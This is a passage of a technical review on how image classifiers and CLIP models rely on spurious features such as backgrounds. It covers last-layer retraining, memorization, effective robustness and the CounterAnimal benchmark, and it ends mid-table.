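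With these corrections, Menon and colleagues found that increasing model size could improve worst-group error, the opposite of what Sagawa and colleagues had reported a year earlier. They claim this only for certain settings. Kirichenko and colleagues later found that refitting on training data, as Menon and colleagues had done, works worse than refitting on held-out data. One likely reason is that the network has already memorized the training exceptions, so their features encode the label through details that new pictures lack.

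In the 2020 Waterbirds sweep, all the models started from the same frozen features, so the larger ones must have done worse because of how they used those features.

### What improves the features

After the last layer is refitted on balanced data, worst-group accuracy mostly measures the quality of the features that layer receives. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares training methods this way on four image tasks and two text tasks.

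On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and group DRO reached 90.6%. Refitting the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. After refitting, none of the methods designed to protect minority groups beat ordinary training by more than one or two points on any task, so their advantage came mainly from a better last layer.

The same was true of regularization. Reweighted networks often got worse on minority groups late in training, but stopping early made little difference once the last layer was refitted. The collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw in their class-balanced networks may therefore have left the features largely intact. On CelebA, training with no penalty on large weights gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the penalty settings before refitting and the highest after it. The strong penalty that group DRO needed in 2019 thus appears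 to have helped the last layer more than the features.

Architecture and pretraining made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. A ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch did much worse than the pretrained versions on Waterbirds and a satellite-image task, and somewhat worse on CelebA.

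Izmailov and colleagues also took a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Fine-tuning the rest of the network on the skewed Waterbirds data before refitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. Most of what DFR recovers on Waterbirds was therefore in the network before it saw the skewed data, and they advise against using the dataset as a main test of feature learning. On the other tasks, training on the target data improved the features of every model they tried.

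### The objection from skin lesions

A higher worst-group accuracy does not prove that a retrained network has stopped using the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) raised this objection in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, after applying DFR to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign pictures showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto malignant pictures to create the missing group for retraining and testing.

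| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, so they report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%.

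Maps of the image regions that activated individual neurons in the retrained network's last feature layer showed that some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch. DFR gave many of the patch neurons a weight of zero, but it kept some mixed neurons, which responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. If a neuron adds the two signals together, a linear layer can remove the patch signal by subtracting a neuron that carries only the patch, but it cannot recover the lesion signal from a neuron that has stopped responding to the lesion.

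These maps alone are weak evidence, and Le and colleagues say they may be inaccurate. The accuracies support their conclusion more strongly. Before retraining, a patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so most of the errors there probably came from having too few malignant training pictures. After retraining, accuracy on these lesions was 13 points higher with a patch than without one. For benign lesions, the gap grew from 6 points to 18.

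This network did better on malignant lesions with patches, whereas a network that took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion would have done worse. A plausible explanation is that the malignant pictures had pasted patches and the benign ones had real patches, so the new layer could learn to tell the two kinds of patch apart. Le and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the balanced set replaced one spurious cue with another.

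The balanced set also had only 60 pictures per group, so some of the trouble may come from fitting the new layer to so little data. The same team confirmed the original result on Waterbirds, where refitting raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6% and left no group below 91%. Their results count against the claim that refitting the last layer is always sufficient, but they don't cast doubt on the benchmark gains.

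Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with texture. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### Neurons that carry the exceptions

Refitting shows what a network could do with its features, but not how it fits the exceptions in its training set. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the channels responsible for fitting these exceptions in a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

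They ranked the channels by how strongly a group's loss depends on each channel's weights (the gradient), and separately by the size of the weights, regardless of group. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured accuracy again. The table gives the size of the change in accuracy after zeroing the three channels with the largest weights.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Change in training, points | Change in test, points |
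|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For waterbirds on land, the three channels affected accuracy on the training pictures far more than on new pictures of the same kind, as expected if they stored details of individual pictures. But the group has only 56 training pictures, so the 10.7-point change in training accuracy amounts to six pictures. Landbirds on water showed the pattern with one channel, where accuracy changed by 4.9 points in training and 0.9 in the test set, but not with three. With the gradient ranking, the largest change in training accuracy was 12 points for a minority group and about 2 for a majority group.

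A bigger problem is that this network had not memorized most of its exceptions. It misclassified more than half of the training landbirds on water and nearly a third of the waterbirds on land. The experiment is evidence about a network that has begun to memorize, and the channels might be less concentrated in a network that fits every training example.

You and colleagues also tried to counteract the memorization. In each round of further training, they made a copy of the network without its most critical neurons and trained the full network to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA. The procedure also changed the loss function, and with the usual cross-entropy loss the Waterbirds gain fell from 17 points to 7. The improvement therefore only partly supports their account of the critical neurons.

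In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) provide better evidence that such neurons do harm. They removed channels one at a time from a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA until its prediction for a chosen training picture flipped. Flipping the prediction took fewer removals for blond men than for other people. Removing the channels tied to one blond man improved worst-group test accuracy in about three quarters of cases.

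FairDropout gives memorization a fixed place in the network. All training examples share some of the neurons in one layer, and each example also gets a random selection of the rest, the memorizing neurons. At test time, only the shared neurons stay on. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45% with the memorizing neurons on and about 80% with them off. In a benchmark without group labels for training or tuning, FairDropout reached 75.6% on CelebA and 77.8% on Waterbirds. Refitting the last layer afterwards on class-balanced data raised these to 77.6% and 89.9%.

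### How memorization removes the incentive

Once a model has memorized a picture of a waterbird on land, its loss on that picture is close to zero, so the picture no longer pushes the model towards using the bird. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a linear model adapted from that of Sagawa and colleagues, trained with and without the noise features that make memorization possible. The spurious feature matches the label in 90% of cases and is made five times as large as the core feature so that the model learns it faster.

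Without the noise, the model first learns the spurious feature and gets the majority right. The minority examples then dominate the loss and shift the weight to the core feature, until the model classifies both groups correctly. With the noise, training starts the same way, but the model fits the minority examples through their noise and never shifts the weight to the core feature. Both models classify their training data perfectly, but Bayat and colleagues prove that, in a limit with many examples and under even stronger conditions on the size of the spurious feature, the model trained with noise predicts new examples from the spurious feature alone.

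This is compatible with the finding that networks learn the core feature anyway, although Bayat and colleagues did not study the features of deep networks. In a linear model, the core feature is already available, and "learning" it means giving it weight. A deep network can have the feature from pretraining, or acquire it during training, and still give it too little weight in the last layer.

Their remedy, memorization-aware training or MAT, relies on the fact that memorization fails on unseen examples. They split the training set at random, train a network on each half, and have each network predict the labels of the other half. These held-out predictions mostly follow the spurious feature. After correcting the probabilities for how often each prediction matches each label, they add them to the loss of a new network with output scores $f(x_i)$:

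$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log \bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)),\ y_i\big)$$

Here $\bar{p}^{\,\mathrm{ho}}$ is the corrected held-out probability of each label. Suppose it is 95% for "landbird" and 5% for "waterbird" when the image shows a waterbird on land. The new network must then score "waterbird" higher than "landbird" by $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, to reach even odds. For a landbird on land with the same held-out probabilities, the loss is already low before the network has learned anything. Relying on the background therefore lowers the loss little, so training pushes the network more toward learning the bird.

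Bayat and colleagues tested MAT without any group labels, even for tuning. They compared it with group DRO using groups that they inferred from the same kind of held-out predictions. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO with inferred groups | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 54.3% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
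| CivilComments | 67.2% | 72.2% | 68.1% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the held-out predictions, since the two ways of using them did about equally well on three of the four tasks. With group labels for tuning, MAT reached 90.5% on CelebA and 74.0% on CivilComments.

They also estimated how much each training picture contributed to its own prediction by comparing the model's confidence in the right label with and without that picture in the training set. Under ordinary training, this self-influence was higher for minority groups in Waterbirds than for majority groups. Under MAT, it was lower overall and similar across groups, so the method reduced memorization as intended.

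MAT still depends on when training stops, because a fixed handicap, like a fixed weight, loses its influence as margins grow. Bayat and colleagues use worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop, inferring the groups where they have no group labels, so training ends before the handicap stops mattering.

Memorization is harmless in some settings. In a regression task with noisy labels, Bayat and colleagues trained models until the loss was almost zero. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used these features only to fit the label noise, which did not hurt its predictions on new data. When the features were ten times stronger, the model relied on them instead of fully learning the curve. Bayat and colleagues equate this second case with the malign overfitting that Wald and colleagues described.

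### Having the core feature and using it

A high worst-group error is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the core feature. Even if a linear classifier can predict the bird type from a network's features, the network's own last layer may still rely on the background. The only way to tell which one the network uses is to test it on examples where the bird type and background conflict.

Correcting the last layer requires examples that break the correlation between the spurious cue and the label, and collecting them requires knowing which cue is spurious. If another cue still matches the label in the balanced set, as the difference between real and pasted patches may have done for the skin lesions, refitting can lead the network to rely on that cue.

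## CLIP's robustness gains and where they come from

The networks in the previous section learned their last layer from labelled examples, and when those examples were skewed, much of the reliance on the background arose in that layer. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can build its last layer from the names of the classes, without labelled examples of the task. It is also a large model, and it classifies sketches, artworks and unusual photographs far more accurately than its predecessors. Its results are the best-known reason to think that larger models rely less on spurious cues.

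### Training on captions and classifying by name

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns text into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both on about 400 million pictures from the web and the text that came with them (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The training task was to find a given picture's text among 32,768 randomly sampled texts, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's introduction to the model.

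Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the list for picture $i$ and the list for text $j$. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss for matching pictures to texts is

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from the rest. A second term matches texts to pictures in the same way. The loss falls as each picture moves closer to its own text than to the other texts, which is why researchers call it contrastive.

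To sort photographs into dogs and cats zero-shot, a user gives CLIP's text encoder "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the text whose embedding is closer to the picture's. The two text embeddings serve as the weights of a linear classifier on the picture's features.

### Effective robustness

Measuring worst-group error requires group labels, which most photograph collections lack. The CLIP studies instead measure how well ImageNet accuracy carries over to other datasets with the same classes. Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on those datasets too, so a high score there may only reflect a better model overall.

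Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that removes this effect. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it for a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$, a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained models, predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its ImageNet accuracy. The difference $\rho$ is the model's effective robustness.

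Suppose that ImageNet-trained models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 40% on sketches, and those with 85% typically score 55%. A new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 60% on sketches has an effective robustness of 20 points. If further training raises its ImageNet accuracy to 85% but leaves its sketch accuracy unchanged at 60%, its effective robustness drops to 5 points.

Effective robustness also depends on more than whether a model relies on spurious features. A network may misclassify a sketch of a dog because it relied on fur texture, or because it is bad at recognizing line drawings.

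### Zero-shot CLIP against an ImageNet network

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in almost the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
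| ImageNet Sketch | Black and white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP's largest lead over the ResNet-101 is on ImageNet-A, but that is also the least fair comparison. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper network from the same family, so it was likely to fail on them too. ObjectNet is the most relevant of these tests to backgrounds, and CLIP classified more than twice as many of its pictures correctly as the ResNet-101 did. But ObjectNet varies rotation and viewpoint along with the background, so the score does not show which of these changes CLIP handled better.

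Radford and colleagues also averaged accuracy over these five shifted datasets and two made from video frames. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted data by up to 75%.

### What happens when CLIP is fitted to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues then froze the same CLIP model's features and fitted a logistic regression on them using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. It fell by 2.8 points on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 4.7 on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and barely changed on the video datasets. The average over all seven shifted datasets fell by about one point.

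An ImageNet model that improved by 9.2 points would normally improve on the shifted data too. The fitted CLIP model did not, so it lost nearly all of its effective robustness and ended up close to the best earlier ImageNet models. Its accuracy was still far higher than the ResNet-101's, at 57.4% on sketches against 25.2%.

OpenAI compares the fitted model to a student who studies for an exam using only past papers. On this account, the new last layer learns patterns that help only on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues asked whether those patterns were spurious correlations but could not answer confidently. Since the features stayed frozen, the change must come from how the last layer combines them. Kirichenko and colleagues had reduced reliance on the background by refitting the last layer on balanced data, and refitting it on a dataset with its own regularities could well increase reliance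 on them.

CLIP's robustness advantage shrinks gradually as the number of labelled examples grows. With 16 labelled pictures per class, a logistic regression on CLIP's features matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but was less robust. Fine-tuning the network's other layers has a similar effect. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

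Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The zero-shot models tended to classify by shape when shape and texture conflicted, and fine-tuning weakened this tendency. Tu and colleagues suspect that standard fine-tuning introduces spurious correlations. Two other fine-tuning methods gave a better balance across their tests. One trains the last layer before the rest of the network, and the other averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

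### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, so its success alone was not enough to identify the cause. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of training images, where those images came from, the use of text in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one ResNet-50 on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend on the shifted datasets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

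These models were weak, however. The caption-trained one reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the text might have helped more at a larger scale. To test this, Fang and colleagues trained another model starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy without improving effective robustness.

They then tried the reverse, training on varied pictures with almost no text. They used 15 million Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection to train a network with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They used no language model, and turned the network into a classifier by fine-tuning it on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

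| Training on YFCC | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two had similar effective robustness, and models trained on YFCC consistently had more than models trained on ImageNet. SimCLR-style training on ImageNet images produced little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against the contrastive loss as the cause. Over a hundred prompt variations also made no real difference. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

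The remaining possible explanation was the number of training images. Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies that had trained models on random subsets of a dataset. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training images. Text helps indirectly, because it lets developers collect varied images without labelling them by hand.

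This finding narrows the cause to the data but does not show which property of the data matters. Models might learn more general features from a web collection, or the collection might simply contain pictures like those in the tests.

### Removing pictures that resemble the tests

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures. They found that LAION contains near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch pictures, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-copies in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close match.

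Their experiment made LAION as unlike the test sets as ImageNet already was:

1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million pictures, and add ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record how similar it is.
3. Remove every picture from the combined set that is more similar to the test picture than that.
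4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

They measured similarity with the features of another CLIP model. The table shows zero-shot accuracies after training on the full and the reduced sets.

| Pictures removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| 8.3 million, similar to ImageNet Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
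| 12.4 million, similar to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

An ImageNet-trained model with 68% accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP beat that by about 36 points before close matches to the test pictures were removed and by about 31 points after, so those matches explained only a small part of the gain.

However, the removal could leave training images in the same style as the test pictures. For a test sketch of a dog, it took out similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of other animals. CLIP would then still have learned what sketches look like, while the ImageNet model had seen hardly any sketches.

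Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues followed this up with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics. By a strict count, renditions made up at least 6.4% of the reduced training set from 2023, or about 12 million pictures, compared with roughly 5,000 in ImageNet.

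They then built a training set of 57 million natural pictures. CLIP models trained only on these did significantly worse on renditions. The smaller number of pictures is unlikely to explain the drop, given the earlier finding that training on random subsets leaves effective robustness unchanged. Much of CLIP's success on sketches and artworks seems to come from having trained on such images.

A sketch of a dog is a counterexample to the spurious correlation between dogs and furry texture. ImageNet has very few such pictures and LAION has millions. The language models that Tu, Lalwani and colleagues studied also got much of their robustness from counterexamples in the training data, though they needed far fewer.

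Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalization to new domains. Their evidence supports this for renditions, but removing lookalikes made no difference on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs. The 2023 model trained on the most reduced set scored 44.4% on ObjectNet, while Radford and colleagues' ResNet-101 scored 32.6% despite its higher ImageNet accuracy. Something else about the web pictures must explain that gain, and a wider range of backgrounds and viewpoints is an obvious candidate.

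### Why this does not contradict the width sweeps

In the 2020 sweeps, Sagawa and colleagues trained every model on the same skewed dataset and changed only its size. CLIP and the ResNet-101 differ in much more than size:

| | Width sweep on CelebA | Zero-shot CLIP against ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | The same at every size | 400 million against 1.3 million |
| Training labels | The task's own, at every size | Web text against the task's own |
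| Architecture | The same, at different widths | Vision transformer against ResNet |
| Measure | Worst-group error | Average accuracy on shifted data |

The harm in the sweeps came from models that memorized the exceptions in a dataset where the cue predicted the label. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on such a dataset for the task in question, so its success does not show that adding parameters would be harmless on a fixed, skewed training set. The closest CLIP experiment to that situation is the logistic regression on ImageNet, where most of the effective robustness disappeared.

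A zero-shot model may still rely on spurious features. Radford and colleagues warn that CLIP can exploit correlations that appear in both its web training images and the test data.

CLIP is also probably not overparameterized in the strict sense. The model in the comparison has about 430 million parameters, or roughly one per training pair, compared with thousands per picture for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. To reach zero training error, CLIP would have to pick the right text for every picture from 32,768 candidates, even when that text has little to do with the picture. If the caption is a file name, for example, CLIP could do this only by memorizing it.

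Two findings fit this view, though neither measures training error. The LAION-trained model misclassified at least 31% of the sketches that had near-copies in its training data. Radford and colleagues found that 21.5% of the pictures in one location-guessing test overlapped with CLIP's training data, but the overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. In both cases the captions may not have contained the answer, so CLIP could have memorized the image-caption pairs without doing better on the test.

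### Varying model size and data size separately

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP models of several sizes on the same data. According to Fang and colleagues, neither size nor architecture affected these models' effective robustness. The amount of data also seems not to matter if its source stays the same. When Tu, Deng and Gedeon tested how CLIP models handle changes in pose, colour, background and other visual factors, models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION image-text pairs all followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's data followed a different one.

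A larger model or more data from the same source thus raises accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted datasets, as in the earlier example, where accuracy rose from 75% to 85% on ImageNet and from 40% to 55% on the shifted data. Larger models are more robust when judged only by accuracy on sketches, but size makes no difference to effective robustness. Some of the disagreement about large models may come from this choice of measure.

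Neither measure isolates a particular cue. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, came closer by ranking ImageNet pictures by how strongly they show spurious features. They used a network whose neurons respond to patterns that people can recognize. For each class, annotators looked at the five most important neurons and marked those that responded to something other than the object, such as water for otters. This gave 630 spurious features across 357 classes. The score of a picture $x$ in class $c$ is

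$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious neurons for the class, $r_i(x)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the picture, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class.

They then compared accuracy on the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures. All 89 models did worse on pictures with weak spurious features, and CLIP models had the largest gap. CLIP can still have high effective robustness, because the gap compares pictures within ImageNet while effective robustness compares ImageNet with other datasets. The ImageNet-trained models also had an advantage, since they had trained on labelled pictures from the same collection, including some otters on land. Mostly the same classes had large gaps in every model, which suggests that the training data matters more than the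 training method.

The missing experiment is to add a known spurious cue to a captioned dataset and train CLIP-type models of several sizes on it, varying the number of image-caption pairs separately. Comparing public models is a weaker substitute because developers choose model size and training data together.

### Newer models

SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP with a different loss, was more robust in some of Tu, Deng and Gedeon's tests, but no training method was best in all of them. Zero-shot CLIP models beat ImageNet models on six of the ten visual factors, did worse on unusual poses and partly hidden objects, and had no clear advantage on backgrounds. In the 2026 comparison of CLIP-like models by Sarridis and colleagues, larger models did not reliably do better on the worst group.

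The evidence on self-supervised models, which learn from images without captions or labels, comes mainly from Fang and colleagues' experiments with SimCLR and similar methods. These experiments predate the largest self-supervised models, such as Meta's DINOv3 from 2025, which trained on far more images. If the source of the training images matters as much for these larger models as it did for the smaller ones, size alone does not reliably predict their robustness.

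## Spurious backgrounds in CLIP itself

CLIP's accuracy on sketches and unusual photographs is weak evidence about whether it relies on cues that are common in its training data. Most web pictures of ducks probably show water, so CLIP could associate waterbirds with water without training on the Waterbirds dataset.

### Zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP zero-shot on Waterbirds. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network from Sagawa and colleagues' talk.

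| Group | Zero-shot CLIP | Network trained on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 88.3% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 70.1% | 60% |
| Landbird on land | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 90.5% | 79% |

When the background conflicted with the bird, CLIP's accuracy fell by 18 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds. These gaps are about half those of the trained network, but too large to be due to chance. The dataset's wrong species labels probably didn't cause them, since they should lower accuracy about equally on both backgrounds.

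A larger CLIP model does better on the worst group. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 72.9% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and 83.6% for the larger ViT-L/14. On UrbanCars the figures were 64.8% and 87.2%. The two models also differ in architecture, and the larger one may simply be better at recognizing birds and cars on any background. The UrbanCars gain is also atypical, since Sarridis and colleagues found almost no relation between size and worst-group accuracy on that task across 194 models.

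Rubinstein and colleagues also removed the backgrounds. A segmentation model divided each picture into pieces, and they put each piece on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the frame. CLIP then classified the piece judged most likely to be the main object. When they chose the piece that gave the right label the highest probability, the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds rose to 96.0%, but this method requires knowing the answer and gives CLIP several chances to be right. When they instead chose the piece for which a set of CLIP models gave the most confident predictions, accuracy was 86.8%, only 3 points above the original.

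### How CounterAnimal was built

Waterbirds pictures are composites. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from real photographs instead:

1. For each of a selection of ImageNet's animal classes, download 300 to 800 recent photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
2. Discard mislabelled, damaged and unclear pictures by hand.
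3. Label each remaining picture with one of 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass or sky.
4. Classify the pictures zero-shot with one CLIP model, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names.
5. Keep the animals whose accuracy differs by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy becomes the easy group and the one with the lowest becomes the hard group.

The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard pictures. The CLIP model used to choose the groups correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

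Later papers often call the two groups "common" and "counter", although Wang and colleagues chose them by accuracy, not by how often each background occurs. They later searched LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, for each animal and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of 44 animals. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once.

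### What size, data and filtering did

Wang and colleagues chose the groups using a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. In such names, ViT stands for vision transformer, the letters B, L, H, G and bigG indicate increasing size, and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into. The table gives their results for other models. The last column, calculated from their reported accuracies, is the error on the hard group divided by the error on the easy group.

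| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Gap, points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
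| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap fell from 20.0 points for the smallest in the table to 10.6 for the largest. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs from the same source, narrowed the gap by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Filtering the data helped more than adding data. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B had a smaller gap than the much larger bigG trained on LAION-2B.

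Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data make CLIP more robust to spurious features, but the error ratios suggest a more modest conclusion. As models grew or their data improved, errors fell by similar proportions in the easy and hard groups, so the hard group still had nearly twice the error of the easy one. The gap in percentage points has to shrink as a model approaches 100% on the easy group, even if the model relies on the background as much as before. Wang and colleagues still found a benefit from size when they repeated the analysis with effective robustness, but their main comparison fits a straight line to the accuracies, which can make models near the top of the scale look more robust than they are.

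The gap also varied widely between animals. ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M had a gap of 0.5 points for sea lions and 67 points for garter snakes, which it recognized in 86% of pictures on grass and 18% of those on earth.

### Whether ImageNet models really do better

ImageNet models had smaller gaps than most CLIP models, which Wang and colleagues present as a reversal of CLIP's advantage on sketches and the other ImageNet variants. The difference looks smaller when comparing models with similar accuracy on the easy group. Among those that scored about 85% on that group, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 75.0% on the hard group, while the two CLIP models scored 70.3% and 73.1%. The ImageNet models had also trained on labelled examples of all 45 animals, whereas CLIP was given only their names.

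Selection is the more serious problem. A model may have its lowest accuracy on a background partly because of quirks in that model, and another model will usually do better on the same background. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure using an ImageNet ResNet-50 to choose the groups.

| Model | Gap when a CLIP ViT-B/32 chose | Gap when an ImageNet ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|
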